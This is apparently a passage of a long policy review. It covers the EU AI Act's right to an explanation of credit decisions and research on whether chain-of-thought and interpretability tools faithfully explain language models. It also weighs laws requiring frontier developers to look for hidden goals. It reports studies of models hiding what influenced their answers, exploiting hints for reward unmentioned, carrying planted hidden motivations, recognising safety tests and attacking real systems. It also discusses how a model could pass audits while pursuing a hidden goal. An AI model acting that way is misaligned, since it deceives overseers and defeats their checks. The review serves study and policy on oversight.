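- Parliament's version covered harm to a person's "socio-economic well-being". The final text covers decisions that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, which is a less natural description of a refused loan.
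- Parliament wanted providers to make systems transparent enough for a user to explain decisions to the people affected. The final Article 13 refers to the deployer's duties in the same chapter of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter.

The last change has the greatest effect on whether an explanation can be true. Dirutigliano and Baldini, following the legal scholar Simona Demková, argue that a deployer often cannot explain a system without help from the provider, which knows how it works. The Act leaves the deployer to negotiate for that help in its contract, and a small deployer may have little bargaining power against a large software company.

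### Article 86 and the GDPR

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing of personal data, with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
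| Exceptions | An authority or court weighs trade secrets and other people's data against the person's right | Exceptions in EU or national law, and any case where EU law already provides the same right |

Article 86 has an important advantage over the GDPR because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. After the SCHUFA ruling, an applicant could get an explanation of a decisive credit score, but not necessarily of how a loan officer had used it. Article 86 also covers the officer's decision if it is based on the system's output.

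The final exception in the table could remove much of this benefit. Dirutigliano and Baldini see the two laws as complementary, but they worry about the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which found a right to an explanation in the GDPR. If that right counts as the same right as the one in Article 86, Article 86 would not apply when a high-risk system decides without meaningful human involvement. It would then matter mainly for decisions that people and systems make together.

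Consumer loans raise the same question, because the EU's consumer credit directive separately gives consumers a right to an explanation. A refused borrower may therefore have little need of Article 86, but a rejected job applicant may have no equivalent right.

### What counts as an adequate explanation

Dirutigliano and Baldini criticise Article 86 for leaving the content of an explanation so open. They suggest an explanation should include the data that most influenced the decision, how the main factors affected it, the rules of the decision process and a causal account that puts the decision in context.

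A causal explanation would be risky. For example, research has found that owning a dog was associated with lower creditworthiness. A bank whose model used this fact could truthfully say that dog owners in its records had repaid less often. To give a cause, the bank would have to explain why owning a dog makes people default. The model does not contain that information, so the bank would probably give a plausible but unsupported explanation, such as vets' bills.

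They warn in general terms about explanations that are plausible but untrue. They also repeat a comparison by Wim De Mulder and Peggy Valcke, who liken demanding explainability without a numerical standard to telling drivers to go slowly without setting a speed limit. But a regulator that wanted such a standard would first have to choose among measures of faithfulness that rank the same explanations differently.

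Enforcement is also weak. A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but the Act does not list Article 86 among the duties that carry this fine. Member states still have to set penalties for breaking Article 86, and anyone can complain to the authority that supervises the system. According to Dirutigliano and Baldini, a missing explanation does not by itself make a private company's decision unlawful. A bank could therefore break Article 86 by failing to explain why it refused a loan, and the refusal could still be valid.

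Nor does the Act clearly oblige deployers to tell people that the right exists. Only its non-binding preamble states that they should.

### Standards, guidelines and compliance practice

Providers are supposed to get the practical detail from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

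The standards most relevant to explanations are still drafts. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists one on transparency and another on human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. This summary does not mention a test of faithfulness, although the final standard could still include one. The human oversight draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body.

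Outsiders have found the drafting process hard to follow. According to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of the experts on the drafting committee and the minutes of one of its working groups. The Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, called in November 2026 for more openness in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The experts' affiliations matter because a provider that sells explanation software would benefit from a standard that accepts its method without a test.

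The Commission has not yet issued guidance on this subject. In May 2026, more than three months late, it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that guidance on how to comply will follow. The 2026 amendments added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to the topics that future guidelines must cover, but did not add Article 86.

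The duties have not started, so there is little evidence of how providers will comply. Attribution dashboards are an obvious option, because Article 14 refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available" and many financial firms already have such tools. The Commission must also create a simplified form for smaller companies' technical documentation. The form will make documents easier to compare, but a provider could fill it in completely and still sell a dashboard that gives wrong reasons for decisions.

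The Act offers some grounds for challenging such a dashboard. Its instructions must be correct, and nobody can "correctly interpret" a score using a tool that misreports what affected it. A provider that advertised LIME as showing the main reasons for a complex model's scores might therefore be in breach if the tool did little better than chance, as it did in the American tests. But the Act does not require anyone to run such a test. It requires providers to measure and report the accuracy of the system's output, not of its explanations.

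The standards might also reward explanations that people find understandable without requiring a check that they are accurate. VDE, a German technical association, takes its definition of explainability from an international software testing report. The definition refers to people's "level of understanding" of how a system reached a result. If a company measured this by asking staff whether they felt they understood, a convincing but false explanation could score well.

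### Whether the 2026 delay moved Article 86

The EU delayed the law's high-risk rules because the standards were late. The Commission first proposed that the rules start only after the standards were ready, with a final deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks welcomed the extra time.

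The amendment postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not mention, so its official start date is still 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, states the general rule that obligations the amendments do not address keep their dates.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet, for two reasons. The first is that Article 86 applies to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), the rule that makes those systems high-risk, has been postponed to December 2027. A court could hold that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until then, or that the Annex III list is clear enough for Article 86 to apply without Article 6(2).

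The second, stronger reason is that under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to "operators" of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date. The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers. Read literally, this exempts a bank from Article 86 for any credit model first sold before 2 December 2027, at least until a significant redesign. A refused applicant's right to an explanation could then be in force but cover none of the models in use.

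A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the regulation's preamble justifies it mainly by providers' need for time to prepare, and explaining a decision does not require a new certificate for the model. But the wording favours the banks, and the exemption could last for years, because a provider may keep selling new copies of an old model if the design stays the same. Lenders retrain credit models, and the regulation does not specify whether retraining on new data is a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

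### A bank with a bought-in credit model

Suppose a bank buys a credit model first sold in 2028, after the delayed duties have started. The model scores applicants from 0 to 100. The bank approves everyone with at least 70 points, refuses everyone below 50 and has a loan officer decide the rest. One applicant scores 58, and the officer refuses her because her job is temporary.

The vendor must give the bank instructions on what the model is for, how accurate it is, how to interpret its scores and how to oversee it. The vendor must also keep the technical documentation ready for the authorities. For a bank, the relevant authority is usually the national financial supervisor, since the EU's AI Office does not take over supervision of financial institutions, as the law firm Cooley explains.

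The bank has to train the loan officer and give him the authority to disagree with the model. Before first using it, the bank must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights and send the results to the authority. It also has to tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system to assess her. If she asks for an explanation under Article 86, it could write:

*Our model gave you a score in the range where an officer decides. The officer refused the loan because your job is temporary.*

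Both sentences accurately describe the model's role and what the officer did. But suppose her file wrongly records a missed payment, which cost her 15 points. With a correct file, she would have scored 73, and the bank would have approved her without asking an officer. The explanation doesn't mention the missed payment, the one fact she could have corrected.

It is unclear whether the missed payment is a "main element of the decision". The bank could argue that the score was an element and that the reasons behind it belong to the vendor. She could reply that an explanation which stops at the score is not meaningful. Parliament's deleted reference to input data would have supported her. (For an ordinary consumer loan she could turn to the consumer credit directive, but someone whom an employer rejected in the same way would have to rely on Article 86.)

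To explain the score of 58, the bank can use whatever tool the vendor supplies, or score her application again without the missed payment. Rescoring shows directly that the missed payment made the difference, but the bank would have to think of removing it, and its contract would have to allow it to score altered applications.

The bank would have a stronger claim to the vendor's help if it sold or used the model under its own name, because it would then normally become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The European Union's 2026 amendments specify that the original vendor owes a new provider technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and access for testing and validation. A bank that only uses the model has no such right to test it, although it must explain the decision to the applicant.

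### Documentation for general-purpose models

The vendor might build its credit tool on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. The Act's separate rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them. The model's developer must document its design, training and testing for the AI Office, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for these duties, so developers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead, though this does not carry the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards do. The documents describe the model as a whole and would not show the vendor why it gave one applicant a score of 58.

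## Explanations of language models, 2023 to 2026

A vendor that builds a credit tool on a large language model has two newer ways to explain a score of 58. It can have the model write out its reasoning before answering, called a chain of thought, or it can use software that translates the model's internal activity into readable concepts or sentences. Both are easier to read than a chart of attributions, but experiments since 2023 show that both, like older methods, can produce plausible explanations that do not describe what the model did. Chains of thought are more reliable on hard problems, which a model often cannot solve without writing out the steps.

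### Testing the chain of thought with hints

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this hint, as well as formatting code that gives the answer away and black squares that mark the correct options.

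In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of adding cues, such as an expert's suggested answer, to reasoning problems. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that the cues systematically changed models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length was not a sign of reliability. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly. A model that learned during training to exploit hints for reward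 mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's training than on its size. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A bank that sent an applicant only the model's final answer would therefore often omit an influence that its staff could see in the chain of thought.

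These percentages also depend on the scoring method. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two similar ones.

A chain of thought can also mention a cue without revealing that the model acted on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, therefore counted only chains of thought that stated an intention to tailor the answer. They asked 15 models about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's views either in the user's message or in the results of a software tool, such as one that retrieves emails. Some of the evidence stated the user's views outright, and some consisted of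 raw messages or browsing history from which the model had to infer them.

The share of all cases in which the answer followed the user's views without the chain of thought recording a decision to do so is:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the views × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's views and 60 per cent of those record the decision to do so, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent of all answers. Every model recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the user's views, and between 8 and 77 percentage points less often when the evidence came through a tool. These figures may overstate the problem, because some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, leaving no decision to record. The result should still concern lenders, because a credit tool would probably retrieve an applicant's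 records through other software instead of reading them in a message.

### When a model needs the text it writes

The hint test can reveal an omission, but it does not show whether the rest of the chain of thought affected the answer. Researchers test this by deleting or altering parts of the text and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 study of 16 models, removed one step at a time. Most general-purpose models gave the same answer anyway, so their written reasoning had little effect on it.

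Some reasoning models depended heavily on the text they wrote. For OpenAI's o4-mini, between 74 and 88 per cent of the steps were necessary on five of the six tasks, and a single step was almost never enough to recover the answer. On the sixth task, medical questions, only 24 per cent were necessary, perhaps because the model wrote shorter explanations. For DeepSeek-R1, more than 90 per cent of the steps were necessary on mathematical word problems, but 40 per cent were when the model judged whether a text was positive or negative. DeepSeek-R1 also mentioned only 39 per cent of the hints in Anthropic's test.

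*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's written reasoning to see whether they carry through to the answer, and argues that the difficulty of the task affects how much the answer depends on that reasoning. This makes sense, because a model may be able to judge the tone of a sentence without writing anything, while a long calculation requires it to keep track of intermediate results.

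The two kinds of test can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant a loan but would approve her if her file didn't contain a note expressing the branch manager's doubts about her. Its chain of thought omits the note and gives her short employment as the reason. When a tester deletes the sentence about employment but leaves the note in the file, the model approves her. The chain of thought fails the hint test because it omits the note, but passes the deletion test because the refusal depended on the sentence about employment.

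*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the information in the question reaches the answer through the text, and unfaithful if the model can bypass the text. By that definition, the reasoning in such a case could be faithful if the note influenced the text and the text then produced the refusal. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* similarly argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be right as an account of how the model works, but the applicant still does not learn about the note that led to the refusal.

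The newest models may also need written reasoning less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A test of o4-mini is therefore weak evidence about the models a vendor would use now.

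### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

If a model does some of its reasoning without writing it down, researchers have to look for it in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute. A single number often responds to several things that seem unrelated. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network trained to separate them. It converts each list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and is trained to rebuild the original list from it. Researchers call each entry in the longer list a feature. They collect passages in which a feature is active, and a language model writes a label for the feature, such as "unpaid debts".

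Researchers often score a feature's label by giving it to a language model along with passages in which some words are marked. The model has to judge whether the marks show where the feature was active. If it is usually right, the label counts as a good explanation.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea behind the 2018 randomisation test to these scores. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially for the larger models. When, as a control, the researchers gave a trained model different random numbers each time a word appeared, the scores fell to near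 chance.

The control suggests why features of a random network can be readable. The network has learned nothing, but it receives the word "bank" as the same numbers every time, so a feature may respond reliably to that word. The label "the word bank" then accurately describes when the feature is active, but does not describe anything the network learned to do.

Features of trained and random networks did differ in other ways. In the later layers of a trained model, features tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while features of the random copies mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with clearer differences. In one, the scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. In the other, sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than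 from a random one. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the average score than on individual features. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random networks.

Other tools share this problem with sparse autoencoders. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare it to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues cite similar results for attributions, probes (simple classifiers that look for a concept in the activations) and even methods that test cause and effect. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against a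 specific alternative.

Another response is to do without the second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can read most neurons directly. In preliminary work on the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the units examined have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent are still not understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. A unit's job can be broad. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

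Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. They would be stronger evidence if compared with the same count for a random network, because Heap and colleagues found readable patterns of activity in networks that had learned nothing.

### Translating activity into text

Two leading laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that one influence was Anthropic's research into whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised its safety tests as tests.

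Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude models had misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems, and investigators needed to know why. Lindsey writes that explaining networks completely has proved difficult, while translating their activations into text is proving tractable.

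Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such translator, built from two more copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both copies are rewarded in training when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For example, when Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, the text showed that Claude had planned to end on "rabbit" before writing the word.

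A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information for the second copy, but not that the text is true as a human would read it. If the first copy always wrote "Tuesday" when the model was about to refuse a loan, the second could learn what "Tuesday" stood for, and the pair would score well. Both copies already know ordinary language when training starts, which presumably makes such a code less likely. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

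The text's statements about the model's input are easy to check, and some are false. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the conversation. Statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check because nobody has the original reasoning to compare them with. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm those themes by other methods.

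Researchers can check more when they know the right answer because they trained it into the model. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the translator, and in less than 3 per cent without it, even when they used other interpretability tools. The translator evidently gave them true information they could not otherwise get, but they still failed in most attempts.

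The results on whether Claude recognises that it is being tested are harder to judge, because nobody knows how often it actually does. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while writing code, the translated text suggested 16 per cent of the time that Claude suspected a test, although its chain of thought never mentioned this. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1 per cent, which is some evidence that the translator detects a real difference between the two settings.

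For some problems, researchers know an intermediate step that the model probably has to take. To name the currency of the country directly north of Spain, for instance, it would normally have to identify France first. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers finds such steps more reliably than earlier versions, partly because it filters out spurious words. They describe the result as preliminary.

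According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Running the translator from the 2026 experiments on every word of a long document is also impractical, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation.

Even if the translation were accurate, it would not show a lender whether a trait had affected a decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text can reveal traits a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. If a lender found "the applicant is a woman" in the translated activity of its credit model, it would know that the model had represented her gender, but not that this had affected her score. To find out, the lender would have to change the details that indicate her gender and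 run the model again.

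## Proposals to require interpretability of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop. One fear is that training could produce a model that behaves well in tests but pursues a hidden goal when it is unlikely to be caught. Some researchers and executives therefore want developers to examine their models' internal workings before releasing them. The main laws on frontier models require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not require this examination.

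### What laboratories and legislators have proposed

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the aim as an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He compared looking for deception by questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. He expected the scan to work within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models through interpretability by 2027. (Its tools are not yet that reliable.)

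Amodei nevertheless opposed a legal duty to scan models, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were more careful. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, hoping that a lead of a year or two would give interpretability research time to catch up.

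Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would similarly require developers to write and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks before they deploy a model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) goes further and calls for compulsory testing and audits, with a power to block models that fail. Such a rule need not involve interpretability.

Bills in the US Congress also focus on tests and audits. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of large models to take part in a federal evaluation programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require safety plans and independent third-party assurance, and would override state safeguards,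 as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* explains. Under a draft "Great American AI Act", the federal government would license the auditors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

### What the EU code and the state laws require

Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code allows developers to release a model only after judging its risks acceptable, and requires them always to assess the risk of losing control of it. The chapter treats a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk. Developers must give evaluators access to the model's activations "as appropriate" and tell the EU's AI Office about changes that affect their safeguards, such as a chain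 of thought becoming harder to read. But the chapter doesn't require anyone to use the activations to explain what the model is doing.

The three American state laws are *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They are very similar, and their main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

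| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published |
| Time limit for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Check by outsiders | Evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 |
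| Duty to interpret the model | None | None | None | None |

All three states require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers must therefore report a hidden goal revealed by such deception, but they do not have to look inside the model for one.

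A developer can create such a duty for itself, because it must follow its own published plan. If it promises in the plan to search every model for hidden goals with interpretability tools, it breaks the law by skipping the search. In New York the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer can avoid this risk by promising nothing about interpretability, and it can drop an existing promise if it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days.

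The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company announces that its tools found no hidden goal and the tools later prove worthless, it has probably not broken this rule as long as it had reasonable grounds to trust them. American lenders have less room for honest mistakes, because the reasons they give must be accurate.

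Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside verification. SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs.

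Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act and its own plan. The law firm Akerman points out that the Act does not let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. If a company's plan is to look for hidden goals by asking the model whether it has any, the auditor only has to confirm that the company did so.

### Whether explanation duties for loans are a fair comparison

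The history of credit explanations suggests an argument against requiring interpretability now. Suppose a law required every developer to report how it knows that its model has no hidden goal. Because no reliable method exists for showing this, developers would use any tool that could produce a report. A company could label millions of features inside its model, search the labels for words like "deceive", find nothing alarming and submit the results. Once several companies had done this, the search could pass for normal practice, as explanation software can in lending.

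A rule could also require a method that researchers later abandon. In 2025 Amodei based his hopes largely on features and the circuits that connect them. By December 2026 Anthropic's team was finding it easier to translate a model's activity into text. A law based on the methods of 2025 would have been out of date within two years.

The opposing argument is that companies will not spend enough on good methods until they need them. In 1970 the US Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut some exhaust gases by 90 per cent within about five years, although they did not yet have the technology. The government had to postpone the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. AI companies respond to legal demand too. Amodei wrote that explanation laws keep opaque models out of some mortgage decisions, and that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to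 industries that value explanations. Illinois is relying on a similar effect for audits. Its law gives people roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Inspectors could measure a car's exhaust, so a carmaker could not meet an emissions standard with a persuasive report, but nobody can directly measure whether a model has a hidden goal. Credit law is the closer parallel, because its duty to give accurate reasons created customers for explanation software long before anyone published an independent test of that software. The case for using law to create demand for interpretability tools is therefore much stronger if the law also specifies a test.

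Frontier developers have more reason than lenders to want accurate explanations of their models. A bank that has refused a loan gains little by giving the applicant grounds to challenge the decision. A developer could be the first to be harmed if its model has a hidden goal, because AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Its incentive to find out is strong early in training, when it can still fix the model cheaply. The incentive weakens once the model is finished and a rival is about to release one, which is when a law would normally require the evidence.

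The explanation would also go to an expert auditor instead of a borrower. Even experts cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, so an auditor's main advantage is the ability to run experiments on the model. Which experiments are possible depends on the access that the law provides.

Mistakes could also do far more harm. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm on that scale is a good reason to require more evidence than for a loan decision. It also makes false reassurance more dangerous, since a government that trusts a worthless scan may allow a release that it would otherwise have restricted.

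The problem is harder than in lending in one respect, because a language model with a hidden goal might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which a credit model cannot do. The EU code tells developers to minimise this risk in their evaluations. Developers could also defeat a scan by accident if they retrain a model every time the scan flags it, because they may end up with a model whose goal the scan can no longer find.

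### Four ways to write the duty

A legislator who wants evidence that a model has no hidden goal could choose among at least four designs:

| Design | Who can check the result | What happens if no method works |
|---|---|---|
| Require an explanation | Nobody, beyond checking that the report is complete | Developers submit reports anyway |
| Require an explanation method that passes a stated faithfulness test | An auditor who knows the right answers | The government stops releases or waives the rule |
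| Allow only certain kinds of model | Anyone who can inspect the model's design | Models outside the permitted kinds stay off the market |
| Test the model's behaviour and give auditors access | The auditors and the regulator | Audits continue, but cannot rule out a well-hidden goal |

Requiring only an explanation is the cheapest design, but also the most likely to repeat the problems with explanations of credit decisions. A regulator could reject a report for being incomplete but not for reaching a wrong conclusion. Publishing the reports would help a little, because outside researchers could criticise the methods.

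A faithfulness test needs cases where somebody knows the right answer. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. An auditor could test a developer similarly by copying its model, training hidden goals into some of the copies, and asking the developer to identify which ones.

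If the law required a method that finds at least 90 per cent of the planted goals, finding ten out of ten would be weak evidence of compliance, because a method that finds only 74 per cent would still find ten in a row about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate below 90 per cent with the same confidence, the developer would have to show that the method finds 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The method would also have to leave most of the copies without planted goals unflagged, because otherwise it could pass the test by flagging every model.

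The pass mark has to be high because a clean result from a weak method is worth very little. Imagine that a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal before anyone scans it. When Anthropic planted a hidden motivation in a model, auditors who used its translation tool found it in at most 15 per cent of attempts. If a scan with that success rate and no false alarms finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to 8.6 per cent:

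(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

With a method that finds 90 per cent of hidden goals, it would fall to 1.1 per cent. But planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by themselves, so a method could find the planted goals in a test and still miss the others.

Every developer today might well fall short of a 90 per cent pass mark. The government would then have to halt releases or else relax or postpone the requirement. The EU postponed its high-risk rules when the standards were late, which suggests that the government would not halt releases. The law could avoid this choice by specifying in advance what a developer may do without a method that passes. For example, it could allow the model to answer questions but not to operate computers by itself.

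Restricting which kinds of model may be used works best where an interpretable alternative exists. Rudin has suggested that, for high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a rule could affect lenders, but it would not affect frontier models, because no interpretable model can do what they do. A stricter rule that allowed only interpretable models would ban frontier models.

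A milder restriction would require models to write out their reasoning in ordinary language. A regulator could easily check that this text exists, but not that it is complete. Chains of thought often leave out factors that changed the answer, so a model could comply without mentioning the goal it was pursuing.

Under the remaining design, auditors test the model's behaviour and can examine its internal activity with any tool they like. For instance, they might give the model a simulated opportunity to switch off its own monitoring. If a tool suggests that the model has recognised the simulation, they can make it more realistic and run it again. A tool that is often wrong can still be useful here, because the auditors treat its output as a lead to follow up.

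The EU code is closer to this design than the Illinois law, because its outside evaluators test the model itself. The European Commission considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. But a developer may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early for qualified ones, finds none, and takes the extra uncertainty into account. The developer also decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

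Somebody has to make that decision under any system of audits, because failing to find a hidden goal does not prove that there is none. Trahan and Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying this standard to a hidden goal would require estimating how likely the model is to have one, which current tests cannot do precisely.

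The law could at least require developers to publish how often their tools find goals that an auditor has planted in a model, without setting a pass mark. This would extend Amodei's disclosure proposal and show regulators how much to trust a scan that finds nothing. Developers could also compete on their scores, although a company with a poor score could still release its model.
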